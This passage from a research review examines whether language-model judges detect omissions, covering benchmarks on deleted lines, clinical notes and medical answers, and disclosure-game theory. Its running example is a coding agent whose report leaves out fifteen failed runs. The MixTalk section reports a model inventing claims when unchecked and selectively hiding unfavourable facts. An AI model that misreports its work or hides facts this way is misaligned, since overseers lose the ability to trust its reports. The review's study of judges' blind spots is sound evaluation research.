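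| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The worded marker raised the averages by 16 to 22 points. Fu and colleagues' summary figure, a 35.7 per cent improvement, is a relative gain averaged over both markers.

The result fits the attention explanation, since markers give attention a target, but they also reveal where the gaps are and how many there are. Instead of comparing the two texts throughout, the model can go to a marker, look up the neighbouring lines in the original and copy out the line between them. Markers would therefore also help a program that compared texts slowly but had no trouble representing gaps.

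The underscores give attention a position just as the words do, yet they raised the averages by only 11 to 14 points. If the models had lacked only a position, the two markers should have helped about equally. The unmarked copy also already has a token at every gap, the line break between the two lines that the deletion brought together. A cleaner experiment would put the same neutral marker between all lines, so that every gap had a conspicuous position but the markers did not reveal where the gaps were.

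Even with every gap labelled, Claude scored only 64.9 per cent on code changes and the other two models scored 46.8 per cent, so something besides finding the gaps must make code difficult.

One possible cause of the failures is the way models split text into tokens. Tong and colleagues inserted spaces into words to see how damaged text affects the task. Scores on contracts and maths problems fell at first, but a few spaces raised scores on code changes. When the space always came after the first character of a word or symbol string, all three models' scores on code rose steadily as more strings were split. The spaces gave no information about which lines were missing. Tong and colleagues think they help by breaking long names such as getUserByEmailAndPassword into units that are easier to match. If so, part of the failure on code comes from difficulty matching lines that are present in both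 versions, which the attention explanation does not cover.

Another possible explanation is the order of the two texts. In both the insertion and deletion tests, one text has lines that the other lacks. In the insertion test, these extra lines are in the second text. Because these models attend only to earlier text, they can compare each line with the original as they process it. In the deletion test, the extra lines are in the first text, so the model processes them before it can compare them with the copy. Showing the copy first would separate the two explanations. The gaps would still have no keys, so the task should stay hard if missing keys are the cause, but become much easier if order is.

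Singhal and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to both ideas. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to compare two versions of a passage and give the first four words of each missing sentence. They then restricted its attention so that each chunk of text could attend only to itself, while the question and answer could attend to everything. Scores hardly changed on this task or on eleven others that can be solved in a single pass through the text. Apparently, the trained model could compare the versions when it wrote the answer and did not need its attention layers to compare them earlier. This is some evidence against the order explanation, at least for a model trained on the task. It is not decisive, because three quarters of the model's layers use a different mechanism that the experiment did not restrict.

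All this evidence comes from what models output when their inputs are altered. Fu and colleagues call for studies of the mechanism, and Tong and colleagues say they could not inspect attention patterns because they used the models through commercial interfaces. The attention explanation remains a plausible hypothesis that the marker experiment weakly supports.

### Results since then

Finding deletions in poems and number sequences may no longer be very difficult for language models. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran AbsenceBench in *Croissant Tasks*, while testing a format for describing machine-learning experiments. A coding agent wrote the test programs twice, once from the AbsenceBench paper and once from a structured description of it, producing two sets of prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025, then answered 3,278 items with each set. It scored 98.6 per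 cent on poems and 100 per cent on number sequences with both sets, but on code changes it scored 23.4 per cent with one and 44.7 per cent with the other.

Changing only the prompt nearly doubled the score on code, a larger difference than that between most of the models in the first table. Fu and colleagues had found a smaller effect on other material. Moving the instructions from before the two texts to after them lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13 points on poems and barely lowered it on code. Benjelloun and colleagues changed the model, the prompts and the program at once, so the rise on poems from the low 70s to 98.6 may not be due to the model alone.

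Their scores also depend heavily on the averaging method. Weighting the three domains equally gives 74.0 and 81.1 per cent for the two sets of prompts, while pooling all the lines gives 91.6 and 96.1, presumably because long poems supply most of the missing lines. A reader who saw only the pooled score could think the task was nearly solved even though the model still missed or misidentified most deleted lines of code.

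Tong and colleagues tested models on three other kinds of text (commercial contracts, code changes and long lists of maths problems), using 100 documents of each. They describe performance on deletions as far from the maximum. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on the contracts, but it did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most conditions and sometimes lowered its score. Adding three worked examples to the prompt also helped Gemini little.

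The newest large models in these published results date from late 2025. The Qwen model that Singhal and colleagues trained is newer, but small. How well the strongest models of autumn 2026 find deleted lines is therefore unknown. Given the results on poems and numbers, the low averages of mid-2025 are a poor guide to how these models would perform.

### Why judging is harder

AbsenceBench asks directly what is missing and supplies a complete original, with the same words in the same order as the copy. A judge is usually asked for a score or a verdict, and the request may not suggest that anything is missing. The judge may also have no original. If it has one, the output it assesses is typically a summary or a report in different words, so to tell whether a fact is missing, the judge has to recognise that fact however it is phrased.

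Comparing two texts is harder when their passages are in different orders, even if the wording is identical. Singhal and colleagues include a version of the deletion task in which they shuffle both texts. With 100 passages in each, a reader needs about 100 comparisons if the order is shared, but may need up to 10,000 if it isn't. On ten tasks where the work grows in this or a similar way, average scores fell from 85 to 51 per cent as the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with a fall from 91 to 79 per cent on the twelve single-pass tasks.

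Markers showing where text had been deleted helped models in AbsenceBench, but they are no use to a judge. Fox and colleagues point out in their work on clinical notes that anyone able to put a marker in the right place would already have found the omission.

Most importantly, AbsenceBench counts every absence as an error, whereas a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. A grader that compares the coding agent's report with the full log of twenty runs will find thousands of lines of output that the report rightly omits, along with fifteen failures that the report should have mentioned. A file-comparison program would list them all as missing, but the grader has to work out which of them the reader needed to know about.

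## Whether judges mark down incomplete outputs

To test whether judges penalize important omissions, experimenters delete a known fact from a sound output and see whether the score falls. The original is the *clean twin* of the damaged version. The two differ only by the deletion, so a consistent drop in score must come from it. In the coding agent example, the clean twin would be an honest report on all twenty runs, and the damaged version would be the same report without the sentence about the failures.

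### Two measures of detection

*Paired discrimination* is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed version below the clean one, with ties counting half. A judge that cannot tell the versions apart gets 0.5. If a judge orders three of ten pairs correctly, gives both versions the same score in six, and prefers the flawed version in one, its paired discrimination is (3 + 6/2) / 10, or 0.6.

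In normal use, the judge sees one output, without a clean version to compare it with, and either flags it or lets it pass. The relevant measure is therefore *single-output detection*, the share of flawed outputs that the judge flags when it sees them alone. Suppose all ten clean versions scored 9 out of 10, and the judge flags any output it scores 7 or lower. The six flawed versions that tied with their clean versions also scored 9, and the one that beat its clean version scored 10. If the other three scored 8, 8 and 6, the judge flags only one of the ten flawed versions.

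A stricter rule that flags anything below 9 would catch three flaws. It would flag no clean versions in this example, because they all happen to score 9. Real outputs differ in quality for many reasons, and a rule strict enough to catch a one-point drop will also flag sound outputs that the judge scores slightly lower. The detection rate therefore means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of flawless outputs that the judge flags. If a judge flags 40 per cent of flawed outputs and 40 per cent of sound ones, its flags provide no information about which outputs are flawed.

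A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties again counting half. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the rule's cutoff. Unlike paired discrimination, it compares outputs about different things, which is closer to the judge's real task.

### Building notes with a known gap

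Fox and colleagues ran a deletion test on 500 pairs of clinical notes. They needed complete notes to start from, which were hard to find. Two public collections match transcripts of consultations with notes that clinicians wrote. A model audited 98 of these notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56 per cent of the discrepancies were missing facts. People did not check these counts, which may be too high, but a note with several gaps cannot serve as the complete version in a pair.

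Fox and colleagues therefore worked from the transcripts. A model given only the transcript listed the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three more model calls checked for unsupported facts, trivial or missing facts, and information that could not have come from the transcript. The team then repaired each clinician's note until it covered the core facts on its list. To check the extraction step, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts. None of the consultations involved real patients.

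Deleting a fact was also difficult, because 32 per cent of the 1,791 facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models from two developers rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues discarded the rejected attempts, but they also made some partial deletions on purpose. A *fragment trace* leaves part of the deleted statement or its immediate neighbour, and a *restatement trace* leaves a second full mention elsewhere in the note.

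Two models graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Without written criteria, two models agreed on such grades only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's κ = 0.18). With criteria, a different pair reached 0.66, and the benchmark used the lower grade where they disagreed.

The main evaluation used 495 pairs, each made up of a flawed note and a clean one. In 293 pairs the flawed note was missing a fact (an omission), and in 202 it contained an added or altered one (a commission). Several flawed notes could be paired with the same clean note, so there were 112 clean notes in total.

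### Eight judges on the same notes

All eight judges used the same model from the GPT family, with reasoning switched off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens. They differed in three ways. Half checked only whether the transcript supported what the note contained, while the others also checked for important omissions. Half answered yes or no, and half gave a score from 0 to 10. Half answered once, and for the rest Fox and colleagues combined eight answers. Each judge was given the transcript and assessed every note three times.

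| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
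| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The upper four rows are weak evidence that judges can't detect omissions, since nobody had asked those judges about missing content. The lower four rows are stronger evidence because those judges were told to look for important omissions, and the best of them still reached only 0.634.

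Most deletions did not change the score. The judge that scored support and completeness a single time ordered 27 per cent of the omission pairs correctly, tied on 63 per cent and reversed the other 10 per cent. These proportions are almost the same as those in the ten-pair example above.

On single notes, the best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the clean ones, a difference that could be noise. If 18 per cent of notes contain an omission, the share that physicians at Davis found in their own, then out of 1,000 notes this judge would flag about 15 with an omission and 53 without. Only 22 per cent of the flagged notes would have an omission, slightly more than the 18 per cent a reviewer would find by picking notes at random.

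The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged far more of the notes with omissions, about 40 per cent, but they also flagged about 32 per cent of the clean notes. Changing the scoring judges' thresholds would not have helped much, since the AUC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58 for all eight designs. By contrast, the simplest judge in the table flagged 84 per cent of the notes with added or altered content, with a false-alarm rate of 8.9 per cent.

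A preference for longer notes would not explain the gap. Because deletions shorten a note and additions lengthen it, a judge with that preference would do better on omissions and worse on additions, which is the opposite of what happened.

Other judges also did worse on omissions than on added or altered content. G-Eval, a published method that scores several named qualities separately, reached 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on added or altered content. A prompt that Fox and colleagues wrote to find omissions, with eight worked examples, reached 0.639 and 0.754. The judge their company uses in production reached 0.518 and 0.886, but its instructions said omissions are not errors. The one exception was a method that lists the facts in the transcript and then checks each of them against the note. It did better on omissions than on added content, and is discussed in the later section on remedies.

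Fox and colleagues explain the gap much as Fu and colleagues explained the AbsenceBench results, by saying that an omission leaves the judge nothing to examine. The pattern fits this explanation, but the test measures only scores, so it cannot show how the judge arrived at them.

### Importance and surviving traces

A judge should not mark down every omission equally, because some omitted facts matter little and others still appear elsewhere in the note. The best of the eight judges responded to both factors, but only weakly.

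| Omissions, best of the eight judges | Pairs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the fact survives | 150 | 0.690 |
| A fragment survives | 86 | 0.607 |
| A full restatement survives | 57 | 0.526 |
| Critical fact | 151 | 0.683 |
| Supporting fact | 103 | 0.586 |
| Peripheral fact | 39 | 0.568 |

Fox and colleagues regard surviving traces as the larger influence, and the breakdown suggests that importance also has a separate effect. Of the 39 peripheral omissions, 29 were complete removals, on which the judge generally did better. If traces alone determined the result, the judge should have scored about 0.66 on the peripheral omissions, but it scored 0.568. With only 39 pairs, this is weak evidence.

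Chance-level performance on restatements does not necessarily show a failure, because a judge may be right to leave the score unchanged if the note still contains the fact. Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of 61 such notes the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a clinician who looked in the expected place would not find it. In 37 of the 61, however, it was in the assessment and plan, which many readers would look at. These cases are better left out of any claim that judges fail to notice missing facts. Without them, the best judge still does much worse on omissions than on added or altered content.

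Some of the omissions the judge missed were clearly important. It passed one note that left out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and another that left out a positive Murphy's sign, an examination finding that points to an inflamed gallbladder.

### A second model, and real notes

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompts. The judges still did better on added or altered content than on omissions. The judge that scored support and completeness reached 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions, and it performed at chance when a restatement of the omitted content remained.

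On single notes, however, Gemini did much better. It flagged 19.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.1 per cent of the clean ones, while the GPT model, with the same prompt, had flagged 4.7 and 5.7 per cent. If 18 per cent of notes contain an omission, about two thirds of Gemini's flags would be correct. Gemini usually gave clean notes exactly 10, so flagging every note with a lower score would have caught 44.9 per cent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 9.6 per cent of the clean notes. Fox and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results, so it may not hold for other notes.

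The claim that a judge's flags carry no information about omissions therefore applies to one model at one setting. Gemini may be the better judge. It may also have benefited from reasoning, which Fox and colleagues set to the lowest level because the provider does not allow users to switch it off. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

The best of the eight GPT judges also did better on real output from commercial scribes than on the constructed notes. Fox and colleagues found that it flagged 29.9 per cent of 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 9.8 per cent of 174 notes in which their companion study had confirmed no fault, a difference too large to be noise. A real note that lacks one fact often lacks others and may have other faults, so the judge could be reacting to the note as a whole rather than to the confirmed omission. The near-chance results come from a harder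 case, in which a note is complete except for a single planted gap.

### How far the clinical results reach

Some of the gap could reflect how Fox and colleagues built the benchmark's pairs. All 202 pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier round of construction, whereas most of the omission pairs were new. When they kept only the new omission pairs, the gap for the best judge widened from 0.305 to 0.329. This counts against that explanation but cannot rule it out, because the new round contained no pairs with added or altered content to compare them with.

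They also ran the best judge on MEDEC, a separate dataset in which physicians had labelled wrong statements in clinical texts. It reached a paired discrimination of 0.827 without any source document. This confirms that the judge can recognise wrong statements that somebody else chose. No comparable outside test exists for the omissions.

The benchmark also sets a stricter standard than medicine does. It tests whether a fact from the transcript appears in the note, but a good clinician may leave some facts out. Fox, who designed the benchmark, was the only physician to check its own items. When he graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, he agreed that three of the seven "critical" facts were critical and lowered the other four by one grade. Some deletions that the benchmark treats as serious may therefore be minor, and a judge that ignored those would be making only a small error.

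Some of the clean notes are also flawed. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check. One "clean" note omitted the patient's age, which the transcript gives as 74. A judge that flagged this omission would be right, but the benchmark would count it as a false alarm.

The authors work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they recommend a remedy they designed, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. However, their own production judge was among those that failed, and they have released the constructed notes, the prompts and the judgements on those notes, which lets others repeat the main test.

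All eight GPT judges answered without reasoning. Fox and colleagues chose this setting because it matches the cost and speed that deployed systems usually allow. The main results are therefore a fair guide to cheap judges that answer immediately, but less informative about judges that can reason through the transcript first. A later section reports results for the same prompts with reasoning.

### Human reviewers

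People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Joshua Biro and others planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors, whereas the language-model judges show a large gap between the two.

The two studies used different tasks and texts, and the physicians did not have a source document beside the message, so the results do not show that physicians find more omissions than judges do. The comparison does suggest that a gap between omissions and other errors is not inevitable when someone reviews a text. Testing people on Fox and colleagues' notes would settle the matter, but the study did not do this.

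### Completeness of medical chatbot answers

When a patient asks a chatbot a question, no transcript defines what the answer should contain. The judge needs enough medical knowledge to notice that, for example, a warning about a drug interaction is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can do this by comparing their verdicts on two sets of unaltered answers with labels based on clinicians' work.

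The first set, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and the mental health of young adults. Clinicians had marked omissions in these answers and graded the possible harm. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission of at least moderate severity, and 34 per cent did. The second set came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, each with criteria written by clinicians. GPT-4.1 applied those criteria to 1,281 answers, and an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than 75 per cent of them. On this measure 77 per cent were incomplete, even though HealthBench supplies them as ideal answers. The HealthBench labels therefore depend partly on a model's judgement and on a demanding cut-off.

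The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training. Each used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question. For the first two, DeLucia and colleagues also tried prompts with worked examples. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, using the five-point scale on HealthBench, but no combination exceeded 0.56 on MedExpert. Medical training did not help. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90 per cent of the incomplete answers would have required reviewing at least 90 per cent of all answers.

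These figures exclude the results from judges applying the clinicians' checklists to HealthBench. The AUC there rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but the labels came from the same checklists, so the high AUC mainly shows that the judges applied a given checklist much as GPT-4.1 had.

The judges differed greatly in how readily they flagged an answer as incomplete. On MedExpert with the three-point scale, Llama caught none of the incomplete answers. With the five-point scale, GPT-5 Mini caught 93 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the answers it flagged were incomplete, about the same share as in the whole set. Its flags were therefore almost uninformative, despite the high detection rate.

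Worked examples made some judges flag more often. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, they raised Llama's F1 score from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a lower threshold for flagging and describe the AUC as flat. The AUC was roughly flat across the study, but Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 in this setting. The same change lowered GPT-5 Mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

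A judge and a clinician can agree that an answer is incomplete for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues compared their explanations when both called an answer incomplete, and found full agreement in only 24.6 per cent of cases. In one case, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn a pregnant woman against using weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge objected that it did not list warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia, in which exercise may be unsafe. A test that compared only the verdicts would count this as a success, but someone who revised the answer using the judge's comment would not have added the warning about weights.

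Between 50 and 81 per cent of the judges' false alarms came from gaps that clinicians considered inessential. In 49 to 77 per cent of the cases where a judge passed an incomplete answer, it had not detected the omission. The low AUC thus reflects differing standards of completeness between judges and clinicians as well as undetected gaps. The study did not compare omissions with added or altered content, so it cannot show that omissions are harder for these judges to detect than other faults. It does support the narrower finding that judges are poor at telling complete medical answers from incomplete ones. This support comes from a different research team and from naturally occurring omissions.

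### High agreement with experts

Some studies report much better results. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, used OpenAI's o3 to look for faults in the reasoning that four models had written about hospital patients. One type of fault was leaving out important facts that were in the patient's record. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 items, and the judge's positive predictive value for omissions was 97.83 per cent, meaning that the expert agreed with nearly all the omissions o3 reported.

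Positive predictive value does not measure how many omissions a judge overlooks, because a judge that is almost always right when it flags an answer may flag very few. On HealthBench, 95 per cent of the answers that Llama flagged with the three-point scale were incomplete, but Llama flagged only 4 per cent of the incomplete answers. Wu and colleagues do not report the share of omissions that o3 found.

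The sample may also have consisted largely of easy cases. According to o3, 87.8 per cent of the reasoning by Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, contained omissions, compared with only 1.7 to 3.0 per cent for the other three models. If the expert's sample drew equally on all four, it would have contained about 47 reported omissions, about 44 of them from Me-LLaMA. This estimate is close to the reported percentage, which equals 45 out of 46. Me-LLaMA's reasoning was usually so thin that o3 called 96.8 per cent of it incomplete. The result is good evidence that a capable judge can recognise gross omissions when asked about them, but it does not show whether o3 would notice one missing allergy in an otherwise thorough note.

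DeLucia and colleagues mention another favourable result, from a 2025 study by Diekmann and others, in which OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with human raters on missing content in 89 per cent of cases. This figure does not correct for chance agreement. In DeLucia and colleagues' own study, the same model was at or near chance in most conditions.

### Tests outside medicine

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) offers a general way to make deletion tests without human labels. It damages a good answer by a fixed rule, then asks a judge which of the two versions is better. One rule cuts off the last part of the answer and another removes names. Other rules shuffle sentences, change numbers or add repetition. The approach resembles *contrast sets*, an earlier technique in which researchers make small, controlled changes to test items, but here the changes test the judge.

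The comparison is valid only if the damage makes the answer worse, and cutting off the end could just remove a superfluous paragraph. The truncated version is also always shorter, so a judge that prefers longer answers will choose correctly even if it fails to detect the omission. The repetition rule helps check for this preference because it makes the worse version longer. The judge preferred the padded version only 7.5 per cent of the time in English, but 25 per cent of the time in Hindi.

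KC tried the method on one small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, with ten answers in each of four languages. Excluding ties, the model chose the undamaged version in 81.5 per cent of the English comparisons and 66 per cent of the Swahili ones. The published scores combine all five kinds of damage, so they do not show how often the judge preferred the complete answer to a truncated one. The task is also much easier than the one in the clinical study, because the judge saw both versions side by side and the truncated ones had lost 30 or 60 per cent of their sentences instead of a single fact.

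*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a 2026 study by Wenhui Chen and others that Fox and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence from outside medicine. It examined models as reviewers of answer keys and found the same asymmetry. A reviewer could question only candidate answers that it could name itself.

BabelJudge also includes rules for damaging the record of an agent's work, such as removing an intermediate step or cutting the record off halfway. A judge would then choose between the full record and the damaged one. This is closer to the case of the coding agent, but KC describes the rules without reporting results.

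## What language models infer from silence

A judge may notice that the coding agent's report gives no total number of runs and still not know what to conclude from the omission. Deletion tests cannot show whether judges draw the right conclusion. In those tests an experimenter removed the fact, so its absence is not evidence of what the output's author knew or wanted.

### The guess after silence

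In the disclosure game behind unraveling, a sender has a quality from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender either proves its quality or stays silent and hopes for a high guess.

A partly naive receiver gives some weight to the belief that silence carries no information. This weight is the *naive share*, χ. If μ is the average quality of all senders, the guess g after silence is

g = χμ + (1 − χ) E[quality | withheld]

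where the last term is the average quality of the senders who stay silent. A receiver with χ = 1 learns nothing from silence, which corresponds to the naive belief that Dai and colleagues define. A receiver with χ = 0 knows who stays silent and draws the right conclusion. The formula applies an idea called *cursed equilibrium*, which Eyster and Rabin introduced in 2005. As *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) explains it, people in this model fail to connect what others do with what others know, but they reason correctly about the rest of the game.

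The table shows what happens in the game for four values of χ, if senders disclose whenever it makes no difference to them.

| χ | Who stays silent | Their average quality | Guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | – | 1 |
| 0.25 | The 1s | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | The 1s and 2s | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | The 1s and 2s | 1.5 | 3 |

With χ = 0, every sender with a quality above 1 discloses. Suppose instead that χ = 0.6. If only the 1s were silent, the receiver would guess 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so a sender with a 2 would do better by staying silent too. Once the 2s join, the average quality of silent senders is 1.5 and the guess rises to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. A sender with a 3 still prefers to disclose, so the process stops there. The receiver then overrates silent senders by 0.9 on average.

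When χ = 1, the same senders hide, but the receiver now overrates them by 1.5. Senders with a 3 never gain from hiding, because the receiver's guess cannot exceed the overall average of 3.

The naive share therefore affects both which numbers senders hide and how far the receiver overestimates them. Up to χ = 1/3, only senders with a 1 stay silent. Above 1/2, senders with a 2 also stay silent, and between these values either pattern can persist. People in Jin and colleagues' experiment guessed about 2.24 when the withheld numbers averaged roughly 1.7, which implies a naive share of about 0.4 under the same formula.

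### When silence is innocent

Unraveling requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the receiver knows the sender has the information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews what happens when either condition fails. If disclosure is costly, senders below some threshold stay silent. If the sender may not have the information, the receiver cannot tell concealment from ignorance.

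Both effects can be large. Suppose that proving a number lowers the sender's payoff by 1.2 points and that the receiver is fully rational. Senders with a 1, 2 or 3 can then all stay silent, and the receiver guesses 2 when no number is disclosed. A sender with a 3 would get only 1.8 points by proving it, while a sender with a 4 still gains by disclosing.

Or suppose disclosure is free but half the senders don't know their own quality. Of ten senders, five are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and their quality averages 3. The other five know their qualities, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two with the lowest stay silent. The seven silent senders average 18/7, or 2.57, which is what a fully rational receiver would guess. An observer who wrongly assumed every sender was informed would compare that guess with 1.5, the average of the two informed senders who stayed silent, and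 conclude that the receiver had a naive share of 0.71.

A judge faces the same problem when an agent's report leaves out its logs. The agent may have lost them in a crash, or a word limit may have left no room for them. How much the judge should infer from the gap depends on how common such innocent reasons are, so an experiment has to control them before it can tell a naive judge from a rational one.

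### Costly claims in MixTalk

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a game called MixTalk. The game comes close to a disclosure test but does not control the reasons for silence. The sender plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or someone selling a used car. The sender has 12 or 24 hidden attributes, each with a value from 0 to 4. The receiver has tools to check half of them, such as an applicant's coding score, but not the other half, such as teamwork.

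The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about, pays for each claim and adds a short statement. The receiver can pay for two to four checks in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones. It then estimates every attribute, including those the sender never mentioned. The sender benefits from high estimates of some attributes and accurate estimates of others. Both players know which attributes are which kind and how the attributes tend to be correlated. If a fully reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender loses everything it would have gained by persuasion.

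Five models each played both roles, with 90 episodes for every pairing of sender and receiver. Mahmud and colleagues measured the receivers' reaction to gaps with a quantity they call *pessimism*:

pessimism = the sum of wᵢ × (μᵢ − θ̂ᵢ) over every attribute i that the sender did not mention

Here μᵢ is the average value of the attribute before any message, θ̂ᵢ is the receiver's estimate, and wᵢ is the attribute's importance to the receiver. The weights of all attributes sum to 1. If an unmentioned attribute has an average of 2 and a weight of 0.1, an estimate of 1 adds 0.1 to the total. A receiver that ignores silence should score about zero.

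The table gives this and other measures for the games with 12 attributes. Disbelief is the total weight of the claims that the receiver's estimate differed from.

| Receiver | Pessimism | Disbelief | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
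| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

All five receivers guessed slightly below the average for attributes that the sender had left out. In the games with 24 attributes, this effect disappeared for Kimi (−0.01), Gemini (0.00) and GPT-4.1-mini (−0.02). One would have expected a larger effect in these games, because pessimism adds up across omitted attributes and the senders omitted much more. By the senders' own weights, the attributes they left out made up on average about 28 per cent of the total importance in the smaller games and 59 per cent in the larger ones.

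Do these figures mean that the receivers were naive? Rearranging the formula for g gives

μ − g = (1 − χ) × (μ − E[quality | withheld])

The left side is the pessimism about a single attribute. It can be near zero because χ is near 1, or because the withheld values were hardly worse than average. The second explanation is plausible in MixTalk. A sender that has to pay for claims will leave out attributes that matter little or cost a lot to mention, whatever their values. When the sender benefits from an accurate estimate, it has no reason to hide a low value. Mahmud and colleagues do not report the true average of the omitted attributes, which is needed to calculate χ.

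The instructions also discouraged inference from silence by telling receivers to use an attribute's default value if they had no relevant information. A model that treated silence as uninformative was arguably following those instructions. Receivers also had to answer in whole numbers, which adds some noise. For an attribute with an average of 2.3, an estimate of 2 counts as mild pessimism even if the model inferred nothing. The results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that models infer little from silence.

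Gemini, as a sender, left out more than most of the others, and Mahmud and colleagues report that this made receivers more pessimistic and hurt its results. But a sender that omits more attributes is marked down more in total, even if receivers mark down each missing attribute by the same small amount. A receiver can also respond to an omission and still misjudge it. In their example, an insurance claimant leaves out the patient's risk factors. The screening agent is pessimistic about these, but it wrongly links their omission with severe complaints and ends up judging the claim too favourably.

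GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five models without built-in reasoning, had by far the worst payoff as a receiver. Its estimates were about as accurate as the others', and almost all of the difference in payoff came from the money it spent on checks. Spending on checks also largely explains why good senders tended to be poor receivers. Kimi, for example, was the best sender in the smaller games and the second-worst receiver, but its accuracy as a receiver was close to Gemini's. The ranking of receivers mainly reflects how little each model spent on checks, and the study's prompt-based improvement method went on to target that spending.

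Mahmud and colleagues tested how credibility affects behaviour in two further variants, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. In one, Grok could make any claim without penalty and the receiver had no way to check it. Grok invented and exaggerated far more. In the other, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute Grok disclosed. Grok largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable attributes, as disclosure theory predicts for a sender facing a naive receiver.

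The receiver's estimates were most accurate and least pessimistic in the full-disclosure variant. Yet Grok was now hiding bad values selectively, which should have made a sceptical receiver wary of silence. However, the comparison involves only one pair of models, and the variants also differed in what claims cost and how much the sender left out.

### Persuasion games and cheap talk

Other experiments have put language models in the receiver's role, but mostly in games that pose a different problem. In a disclosure game, the sender's message has to be true. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines such a message as a set of possibilities that must include the real one. A sender with a 2 may say "2", "at most 3" or "somewhere from 1 to 5", but not "at least 3". Saying "somewhere from 1 to 5" amounts to silence. The receiver can trust the message but has to work out why the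 sender was not more precise.

In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender chooses a rule for what it will reveal before it learns the facts, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Information Bargaining*). For example, an agent might announce that it will report every fourth run, whatever the result. The receiver then has no reason to be suspicious about the missing runs. It needs to apply Bayes' rule to a known procedure, whereas in a disclosure game it has to deduce the procedure from the sender's interests.

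In *cheap talk*, the sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver doesn't know whether a message is true or what rule produced it. The receiver mainly has to decide how far to believe the sender. Good performance in one of these games is therefore weak evidence about performance in the others.

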